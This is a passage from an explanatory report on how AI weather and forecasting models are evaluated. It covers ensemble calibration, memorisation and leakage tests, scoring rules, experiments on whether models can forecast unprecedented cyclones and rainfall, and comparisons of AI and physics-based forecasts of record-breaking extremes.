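ratio = √[average variance / (mean squared error − average variance/M)]

The subtraction removes the extra error that comes from having only M members. A calibrated ensemble should have a ratio of about 1, and a lower ratio means the ensemble is too narrow. A 16-member rain ensemble in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) had a ratio of about 0.43, so its errors were more than twice its spread. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports a ratio near 1 for its own global ensemble and finds that GenCast's was mostly too wide. The paper also suggests that its own ensemble was too narrow early in the forecast because all members started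 from the same conditions, which is a different problem from mode collapse.

*Xaurora* points out that an average ratio of 1 can hide errors in particular places. If half of all locations have a spread of 1 and an error of 2, and the other half have a spread of 2 and an error of 1, the overall ratio is 1 even though every local spread is wrong. Grouping locations by their spread and checking each group would reveal the problem.

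The ratio is also insensitive to rare modes. Suppose 99% of floods have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the other 1% vary just as much but crest 3 metres higher on average. A large ensemble that never includes the higher floods would still have a ratio of about 0.96, and its rank histogram would barely change. Both tests usually examine one variable at a time, so they can miss the unrealistic combinations that Howard and Barnes found in sea-level forecasts. Random draws from past weather for the same date could pass both tests without providing any information specific to the coming week.

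### Checking output against physics and sources

One physical check is whether a generated flood conserves water. For example, 50 millimetres of rain on a basin of 100 square kilometres supplies 5 million cubic metres. If snow, soil and reservoirs could have added only 1 million more, a generated flood that carries 8 million cubic metres out of the basin is impossible. Developers can make similar checks on the mass and energy of the atmosphere.

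However, the training data may not conserve water exactly. Many weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Reanalysis repeatedly adjusts the physics-based model towards the observations, and these adjustments can add or remove water. Developers should therefore compare the imbalance in generated weather with the imbalance in the training data. This check won't detect a storm that conserves water but is in the wrong place.

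A spatial spectrum shows how much of the variation in a map occurs at each scale. A blurred rain map has too little variation over short distances, and a noisy one has too much. But the spectrum doesn't show where the variation occurs, so moving a storm has little effect on it, and a map of random texture can have the same spectrum as a map of a hurricane.

For text, one option is to ask a language model the same question several times. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed a measure of disagreement called semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024. It groups answers that have the same meaning and then calculates

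semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers all give the same address for a shelter, the entropy is 0. If six give one address, three give another and one gives a third, it is 0.90. A high value suggests that the model doesn't know the address. A low value doesn't prove that the answer is right, because the model may consistently repeat an outdated address. The measure also suits only questions with one correct answer. A planner who asks for possible flood scenarios wants the answers to differ.

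Checking against sources can catch errors that a model repeats consistently. A person or a program divides an answer into claims and looks for each one in a trusted document. This detects unsupported claims, but it doesn't detect omissions unless someone also checks that the answer includes everything important in the document. It also can't detect errors in the document itself.

### Looking for copies

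Developers can detect copying with a distance ratio like that of Palma and colleagues, which compares how far generated examples and unseen real examples are from their nearest training examples. They should hold out whole storms rather than individual hours, because two maps from the same storm may be nearly identical.

Nishankar and colleagues could not make this comparison for their own diffusion model because they had trained it on every patient. To test for copying, they instead counted the generated scans that were closer to a real scan than the median distance between a real scan and its nearest real neighbour. By definition, about half of the real scans are that close to another real scan, so a rate of 50% would not be evidence of copying. Their standard comparison set contained 500 scans and the training data 38,781, so the test could miss copies of training scans outside that set.

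Average distances can hide a few copies, so the smallest distances deserve particular attention. Mode collapse can also look like copying. If a model generates only common winter floods, its outputs will tend to be close to the training data because the record contains many similar floods. Comparing them only with held-out winter floods would reduce this confusion. The choice of distance also matters, because a test that compares maps point by point may miss a storm copied to a different location.

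Membership tests try to determine whether a particular example was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability or predicts it with unusually little error. They can reveal memorisation that doesn't appear in ordinary output. But *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites evidence that these tests perform little better than chance on the initial training data of large language models. Some apparent successes came from comparing older training text with newer unseen text, so the tests may only have detected the difference in age.

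### The Brier score and CRPS

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)² over many forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of a 20% chance of flooding scores 0.04 if there is no flood and 0.64 if there is. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

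The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to quantities such as river levels. It adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. For an ensemble, it equals

CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

The second average includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero. For a point forecast, CRPS is the absolute error. The table shows the scores for the river whose floods are equally likely to crest at 2 metres or 6 metres.

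| Forecast | CRPS if crest is 2 m | CRPS if crest is 6 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the members at 2 m, half at 6 m | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Bell curve with mean 4 m and standard deviation 2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| All members at 4 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| All members at 2 m | 0 m | 4 m | 2 m |

The correct distribution has the best average CRPS, but a blurred forecast and a collapsed one receive the same score. The bell curve scores only slightly worse than the correct forecast, even though 38% of its crests are between 3 and 5 metres, where no flood can crest. CRPS compares whole forecasts with outcomes and doesn't measure whether each member is possible.

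### How rare events limit testing

A model may give flooding a substantial probability even if none of its ensemble's 50 members shows a flood. If that probability is p, the chance that 50 independent members all show no flood is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. The 95% upper bound on the model's probability is therefore about 6%, which could be high enough to justify a warning if the flood would be severe. With 1,000 members and no flood, the bound falls to 0.3%. Adding members improves the estimate of the model's probability but doesn't show whether that probability is correct.

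Checking this requires real events, but a given place has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of having no once-in-a-century event in ten test years. Even when such events occur, a model that ignores them does almost as well on ordinary scores as a correct one. If a flood has a 1% yearly chance, a correct forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, while a forecast of zero has an expected score of 0.0100. It would take about 1,600 independent forecasts for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Testing at many places helps, but the same storms often hit neighbouring places. Scoring only the events that occurred is not a solution, because it would favour a model that always predicts disaster.

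Short test periods also make broader problems hard to confirm. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) found that a group of AI climate models produced too narrow a range for three variables over the test period, but for monthly data the sample was too small for the results to be statistically significant.

### When a model already knows the answer

Testing a model on past events is quick because the outcomes are already known, but a language model's training data may include those outcomes. The model can then appear to forecast an outcome it has memorised. Developers of weather models can reduce this problem by withholding whole years from training. Establishing what the training data contained is much harder for a language model trained on much of the internet.

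*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which answers can leak, including through the choice of questions. For example, a test written in 2025 might ask, from the viewpoint of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can be scored in 2025 only if the answer is "no". In one set of test questions, at least 3.8% could be answered without forecasting because they concerned events that had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons.

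Search engines can also leak information from after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got a wrongly dated page and an article about the Electoral College. That date became prominently linked to US politics only after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A model's stated training cutoff is not a reliable safeguard either. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when the prompt gave a later cutoff, its answer included the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. Paleka and colleagues note that this could have been a guess, because people were already discussing a possible visit in October.

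*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a language model to ignore later information fails because the model can't reliably identify which of its knowledge dates from after the forecast date. The paper's method instead splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and keeps only those it can verify were available by that date.

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this can give a false alarm. They tested five models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data legitimately contains more information about the circumstances of an event soon after the cutoff than about those of an event many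 months later. Zhang and Stadie proved that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this advantage from leakage or skill.

One experiment measured the effect of leakage directly by training two copies of a language model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents included the outcomes. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Leakage can therefore make a model look best at forecasting surprises, which emergency managers most need to know about.

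Partial recall is enough to distort a score. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement that full recall would produce.

The evidence for leakage in widely used models is mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger for events just before its training cutoff than for events just after it, which suggests leakage. When they compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, the difference was 0.034 and not statistically significant. Three other models showed no significant leakage at their own cutoffs, but these tests could reliably detect only effects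 of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more.

### Forecasting events that have not happened

Paleka and colleagues regard forecasts of unresolved questions as the gold standard, because nobody yet knows the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such tests in its FutureEval series. In the spring 2026 tournament, it scored 173 AI systems on 297 questions that would resolve between January and May.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. On the individual leaderboard, professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the team of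 ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points.

ForecastBench, a separate test of forecasts about future events, gives similar results. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people with exceptional forecasting records. However, those people last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

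These results are good evidence of skill because the systems could not have memorised the outcomes, but they don't show how well the systems would forecast a rare disaster. A tournament that lasts a few months can include hundreds of ordinary questions, but the chance of a once-in-a-century flood at any one place during that time is well under 1%.

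## Can a model forecast an event stronger than any it was trained on?

Forecasters can test whether a model would predict an unprecedented disaster without waiting for one to happen. They remove the strongest past events from the training data and test the model on events of that strength. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, a weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones failed to forecast them. It did much better when its training data included strong cyclones from another ocean.

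### Training a model without strong cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested FourCastNet, an Nvidia model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record doesn't contain one. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm strengthens.

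The full training set covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, the European Centre's reanalysis. To remove Category 3–5 cyclones, the researchers deleted every global weather map on which pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including all the ordinary weather on those maps, so they made a control set of the same size and seasonal mix by deleting maps at random while keeping all those with strong cyclones. Two more sets left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained 25 models, five on each set, starting from different random weights.

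They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they treated as Category 5. For each storm, they ran the five networks trained on each training set from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per training set.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All data | Storms intensify, but somewhat too little |
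| A quarter of maps deleted at random | About the same as with all data |
| No Category 3–5 cyclones anywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No Category 3–5 cyclones in one ocean basin | Storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. When the model was trained on the full set or the control set, almost all 255 forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Without strong cyclones in the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. An emergency manager who trusted these forecasts because they agreed would have been badly misled.

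The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, they had some skill for the first day, but then the predicted storm almost stopped strengthening. When they began a day after it did, the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, and the model weakened it. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

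A lack of strong tropical storms in the training data explains the model's failure better than a lack of low pressures, since the data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when moisture condenses. In the tropics, very low pressure almost always comes with very strong wind, but the link is much weaker elsewhere. The model could not apply what it had learned from storms outside the tropics to tropical cyclones.

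The model could transfer what it had learned between oceans. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones everywhere, about 51% of what they removed came from the Western Pacific and only about 9% from the North Atlantic, so leaving out the Western Pacific's strong cyclones was the harder test. The model still performed about as well as the fully trained one on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. They suggest that it did worse on the others partly because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from.

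Another test was whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance. In a mature cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces that push it outwards. ERA5 showed this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The model trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well without learning the balance, so building the balance into training might not help a model forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on.

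### Why average scores hide the failure

The models trained with and without strong cyclones had similar accuracy for global weather, for tropical weather as a whole and for Category 1–2 cyclones, so someone who checked only these scores would not have suspected a problem.

Doubling a model's errors inside cyclones barely changes its average error, because cyclones cover so little of the globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. Suppose two models have the same typical error everywhere, except that the second model's errors are twice as large inside cyclones. Its mean squared error is then 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 4 = 1.015 times the first model's, and its root mean squared error is about 0.7% higher. Strong cyclones cover an even smaller area, so doubling the errors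 only inside those would raise the average even less.

Scores for cyclone tracks don't reveal the failure either. The model trained without strong cyclones predicted their paths about as well as the model trained with them, because a cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. A warning based on its forecast would have covered roughly the right stretch of coast but described a much weaker storm than the real one.

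### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai and other parts of the United Arab Emirates. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that the highest 24-hour total at any station was 259.5 millimetres, and that Dubai Airport had 144 millimetres, about a year and a half's worth of rain. Two AI models forecast the storm well, although AI models might have been expected to miss it.

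Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined AI forecasts from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, the European Centre's AIFS and a third model, FuXi. They averaged the rain over a square 100 kilometres on each side, so their totals are lower than those at individual stations. In ERA5, the peak was 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value for the same area between 1979 and 2021 was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast peaks of more than 50 millimetres. FuXi got the timing and location right but forecast only about 25 millimetres.

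A model could forecast such an event in two ways:

- **Extrapolation** means applying what the model learned from weaker events to a stronger one. For Dubai, the model would have to learn from the area's earlier, lighter storms.
- **Translocation** means applying what the model learned from equally strong or stronger events of the same physical kind in other places.

The storm was new to Dubai, but the training data, ERA5, contained many winter storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north that brought at least as much rain. One brought 126 millimetres in 12 hours. The southerly wind and humidity near Dubai were each high but not unprecedented there. Only their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture north, was new to the area.

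To test for translocation, the researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on data from 2008 to 2017 after capping the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres in 12 hours and leaving the data for the Dubai area unchanged. Its forecast peak for Dubai fell to just above 30 millimetres, though the cap should have made little difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms. It still predicted the pressure and wind patterns correctly, and its global accuracy barely changed across 72 other forecasts.

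This is good evidence that rain in other places affects the model's forecasts for Dubai. It is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, because capping rain is different from withholding storms. The altered data still contained moist, powerful storms, but with too little rain, so GraphCast learned a false relationship instead of having no examples to learn from. Retraining the model from scratch without those storms would have been a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

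They also looked for extrapolation, using the five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020–2023. Each produced 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours, which is within the range of GraphCast's training data, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres. A model that underestimates events within its training range is unlikely to forecast events beyond it. However, smoothing may explain much of the shortfall, so a forecast that is too weak doesn't prove that a model can't extrapolate. For example, FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 millimetres five days ahead to 44 millimetres one day ahead, although the local record contained no such storm.

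The distinction matters for places with short records. A valley that has never had a flood on frozen ground may still get useful forecasts if the training data include such floods in other valleys. Those examples won't be enough if the next flood is larger than any of its kind anywhere. *FAST-ML* (2026) describes a similar transfer between places, in which a cyclone model trained only on North Atlantic storms kept its skill in the Eastern Pacific. However, that model has physical equations built in, which may account for some of the transfer.

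### How far the cyclone result applies

The cyclone experiment tested a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5. The model's forecasts went slightly beyond its training data, reaching about 980 hPa when the lowest tropical pressure in that data was 988 hPa. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a model trained on every recorded cyclone could forecast one slightly stronger than any of them. In the Dubai study, Sun and colleagues likewise say that neither experiment excludes some extrapolation.

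They tested one model on one kind of hazard, mainly because FourCastNet needs little enough computing power to be trained 25 times. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, because these also learn how one state of the weather leads to the next without solving physical equations. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support by describing a 2019 experiment with Lorenz-63, a set of three chaotic equations. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on the system's full range of behaviour, but did very poorly on any part that the researchers had withheld.

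The experiment is only indirect evidence about generative models, because FourCastNet is an older model that makes point forecasts. The experiment also tests only the effect of missing training data, not the other causes of mode collapse.

A generative model trained without strong cyclones might still produce some if the probabilities it learned declined gradually beyond the strongest training example instead of dropping to zero. But the training data would not determine how quickly they should decline. Smoothing lets a diffusion model fill the gap between 2-metre and 6-metre floods, but it does not similarly indicate how often an 8-metre flood should occur.

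### Evidence from ensemble models

Researchers could repeat the experiment directly by retraining an ensemble model such as GenCast without Category 3–5 cyclones. They would then check whether a realistic share of its members reached Category 5, since the average of a good ensemble can be weaker than the storm that occurs. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and found that independent tests of generative and ensemble models on unprecedented events are largely lacking.

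The closest test comes from StormGen, a regional model. Its developers withheld the most extreme Texas rainstorms, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports that the model still generated storms in the excluded range.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) challenges the broader claim that AI forecasts fail beyond past extremes. It reports that four AI ensembles still outperformed a physics-based one for heat beyond local records. But each record was for a particular place and calendar month, and a record temperature for April may be ordinary for July, or for April somewhere else. The result is therefore compatible with translocation and doesn't settle whether the models can extrapolate.

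Chalumeau and colleagues tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 cyclones. They withheld no storms from training, so their results show how well current ensembles forecast strong cyclones when the training data include some. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability density than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble did. However, FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble came closer.

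The training data may be partly responsible, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. FGN and the operational version of GenCast were trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on the European Centre's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, but their forecast intensities remained close to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training may still be influencing the models.

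Forecasts of winds that are too weak can be at least partly corrected. *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a simple machine-learning correction to AIFS that makes its intensity forecasts competitive with those of the best operational systems, even for storms that strengthen rapidly. The correction was trained on storms from 2016 to 2024, so its success doesn't show that it would work for a storm stronger than any of those. Sun and colleagues propose addressing this by adding stronger storms from physics-based simulations to the training data.

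Some models can produce events beyond the historical record, but these events may not be realistic. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make a weather model turn the storm towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and Hakim and Agrawal don't know how this affected the result.

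A model that generates events stronger than any in its training data may still generate them at the wrong rate. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) analysed 10,560 years of weather from an AI climate model and found extremes outside the range of its ERA5 training data. The paper's estimates of how severe rare events can be are reliable only if the model imitates real weather well, which Paciorek and Cooley say needs more investigation. ERA5 is far too short to check whether the model produces such extremes at the right rate. Researchers could instead train a model on a few decades of a long physics-based simulation, then compare the extremes it generates with those in the rest of the simulation.

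## Do AI weather forecasts understate record-breaking extremes?

AI point forecasts understate record-breaking weather, largely because they predict an average of the possible outcomes. AI ensembles predict a range of outcomes instead, and in tests on 2022 weather they generally forecast record heat and cold better than the leading physics-based ensemble. The hurricane winds they forecast are still too weak. Researchers argued over the question throughout 2026, and much of the disagreement came from how they scored the forecasts and which dataset they treated as the truth.

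### The case for physics-based forecasts

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI point forecasts (GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather) with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast, which is a single run rather than an ensemble. For each calendar month and each land location outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these limits in the test year counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one value at one grid point at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

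Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. HRES also did better in 2018. The AI models forecast too few records, and their underestimates grew almost linearly with how far an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

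Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using two-day forecasts of the records in ERA5. When each model is judged against the dataset it was built to match, the typical error for record heat was 0.87°C for HRES and 1.42 to 1.48°C for the AI models. For record cold it was 1.25°C for HRES and 1.91 to 2.26°C for the AI models, and for record wind it was 1.16 metres per second for HRES and 1.50 to 1.60 for the AI models.

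### Why an average falls short of a record

AI point forecasts tend towards the average because of how developers train them. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. There is a 16% chance of a new record, but a forecast of the average would be 38°C, which is below the record.

If the record falls, the temperature will be 41.1°C on average, so the forecast will be 3.1°C too low on average. If the temperature beats the record by at least 1°C, the average shortfall is 3.9°C, and if it does so by at least 2°C, 4.7°C. The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin over the record, although nothing caps the forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues proved that, in general, selecting more extreme outcomes never reduces the average shortfall of an ideal forecast of the mean. The pattern Zhang and colleagues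 found is therefore not evidence of a cap, though it doesn't rule one out.

Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred also rewards over-warning, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The table compares three ways to forecast the temperature in the example.

| Forecast | Typical error on record days | Typical error on all days | How often it predicts a record |
|---|---|---|---|
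| The average, 38°C | 3.2°C | 2.0°C | Never |
| One run drawn from the correct distribution | 3.8°C | 2.8°C | 16% of days |
| Always 41°C | 0.9°C | 3.6°C | Every day |

The forecast that always predicts a record does best on record days and worst overall. The table also shows that averaging can't fully explain the success of HRES. Like the forecast in the second row, HRES gives one possible outcome instead of an average. A correct run of this kind predicts records as often as they occur, but its errors on record days are larger than those of the average forecast, because on those days it is just as low on average and also has random error. HRES must have gained its advantage in some other way, such as by having better information about the coming weather, predicting too many records or resembling the dataset used as the truth.

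### Misses and false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both missed records and false alarms. The group includes the lead author of the original study. They tested forecasts for 2022 at lead times of one to ten days, used the same definition of a record and judged every model against the same dataset. For record heat, HRES missed 47% of records, and 65% of the records it forecast were false alarms. Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, missed 73%, but only 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. The table converts these rates to numbers per 100 heat records that occurred.

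| Forecast | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. Of the two, HRES would be better for a user who loses at least 3.4 times as much from a missed record as from a false alarm. A hospital preparing for dangerous heat might well be such a user, while a business that closes whenever a record is forecast might not.

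HRES forecast too many heat records, about 152 for every 100 that occurred. It forecast roughly the right number of cold and wind records, so general over-warning doesn't explain its advantage for those. The AI models did especially poorly on wind records. Aurora missed 90% of them and Pangu-Weather 96%, compared with 62% for HRES.

Rankings reverse between metrics because the metrics penalise these errors differently. When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only where a record had occurred, HRES generally came first, as in the original study. They also used a version of squared error that covers every forecast but counts only values beyond the record. On that measure, at lead times of several days, HRES came last by a wide margin and Aurora usually came first.

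The second metric isn't neutral either, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 39°C followed by a temperature of 41°C adds 1 to the score, while a forecast of 41°C followed by a temperature of 39°C adds 3, although both forecasts are wrong by 2°C. An emergency manager who cares more about misses would want the opposite weighting. False alarms made up 86% of the HRES score for heat, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's. The metric also gives its best expected score to a forecast of the average, which is close to what AI point models learn to produce.

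A third method first converts each point forecast into probabilities, based on what happened when the model made similar forecasts. This removes much of the penalty for a model whose forecasts are consistently too moderate or too extreme. With this method, the differences between the models were much smaller, although Pangu-Weather still tended to do worst. The forecasts contained similar amounts of information about coming records, and the models differed mainly in how readily they predicted one.

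An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), applied the same kind of conversion to forecasts for 2020. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most information about extremes in most settings, and the ranking changed little for thresholds as high as the record. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same forecasts they scored, so the results show each model's potential. A weather service would have to fit it to past forecasts and might gain less.

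Zhang and colleagues checked for the forecaster's dilemma by selecting cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This selection doesn't reward over-warning, and HRES still had smaller errors. When Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases this way for heat, however, the more accurate model depended on the dataset they used as the truth.

### Which dataset counts as the truth?

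Thermometers don't cover the whole globe, so researchers usually compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. One reconstruction, ERA5, comes from an older version of the European Centre's model with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres. Another, the Centre's operational analysis, comes from a newer version with a spacing of about 9 kilometres and is the starting state for HRES. Each has its own biases. HRES tends to share those of the operational analysis, and a model trained on ERA5 tends to inherit those of ERA5.

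The effect can be larger than the difference between the models. The table shows typical errors in Van Velthoven and colleagues' two-day forecasts for 2020. The forecasts and the selected records are the same in every column, and only the dataset used to measure the errors changes.

| Forecast | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
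|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES is clearly worst when judged against ERA5 and clearly best when judged against the operational analysis. The ranking for cold reverses in the same way. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging HRES against the operational analysis and the ERA5-trained models against ERA5. This is meant to be fair to both, but the models then have different targets.

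HRES has the smallest wind errors against both datasets, so wind provides stronger evidence of a real weakness in AI point forecasts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because HRES forecast 4,438 wind records while ERA5 contained only 2,676, and a comparison with ERA5 on record days alone favours HRES for forecasting too many records. When both HRES and an AI model forecast a wind record, the AI model had smaller errors against ERA5.

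Many heat records appear in only one of the two datasets. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 in 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 were in both, although many of the others were close together in place and time. One reason is that both counts use ERA5 for the old records. Where the operational analysis is usually warmer than ERA5, it will often exceed the ERA5 record without any unusual weather. For example, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that over the tropical Atlantic the operational analysis broke heat records almost every month, while ERA5 broke few.

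Weather stations provide a more direct check. *Extreme Weather Bench*, a set of test cases from 2020 to 2024 by McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), uses station readings for heatwaves and freezes where enough are available. It also includes marginally extreme days, so that a model can't do well just by over-warning. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, forecast the peak temperature better than HRES at every lead time, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did not. None of the three beat HRES on the highest overnight minimum, which matters because people who can't cool down at night are at greater risk. All three did better than HRES on the marginal days. On days with a marginal risk of severe thunderstorms, however, the AI models generally overstated the risk.

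### How AI ensembles forecast record heat and cold

An average is hard to compare fairly with a single run, so Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN (which Google distributes as WeatherNext 2), with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The forecasts covered land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead, and the main comparison used the operational analysis as the truth.

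In three-day forecasts of whether a heat record would be broken, FGN's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically before issuing forecasts, so the comparison also included a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble. Its score was 14% better than the uncorrected version's, but still worse than both AI models' scores.

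Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN and 11% to 21% for GenCast. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records this way. If a perfect 50-member ensemble gives a record a 16% chance of being broken, as in the earlier example, and it is broken, the new record has a 12% chance of being hotter than every member. If the ensemble gave it only a 2% chance, that probability would be 63%. The percentages alone don't show whether an ensemble is good, but all the ensembles were tested on the same records, and the AI ensembles missed far fewer.

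The physics-based ensemble was too narrow. At short lead times, its spread was 65% to 70% of its typical error, and the observed temperature was above all its members much more often than below them. The statistical correction reduced the share of records hotter than every member to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for FGN, but it did this partly by overcorrecting. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the original ensemble's three-day probabilities added up to about 68, the corrected ensemble's to about 139 and FGN's to about 103.

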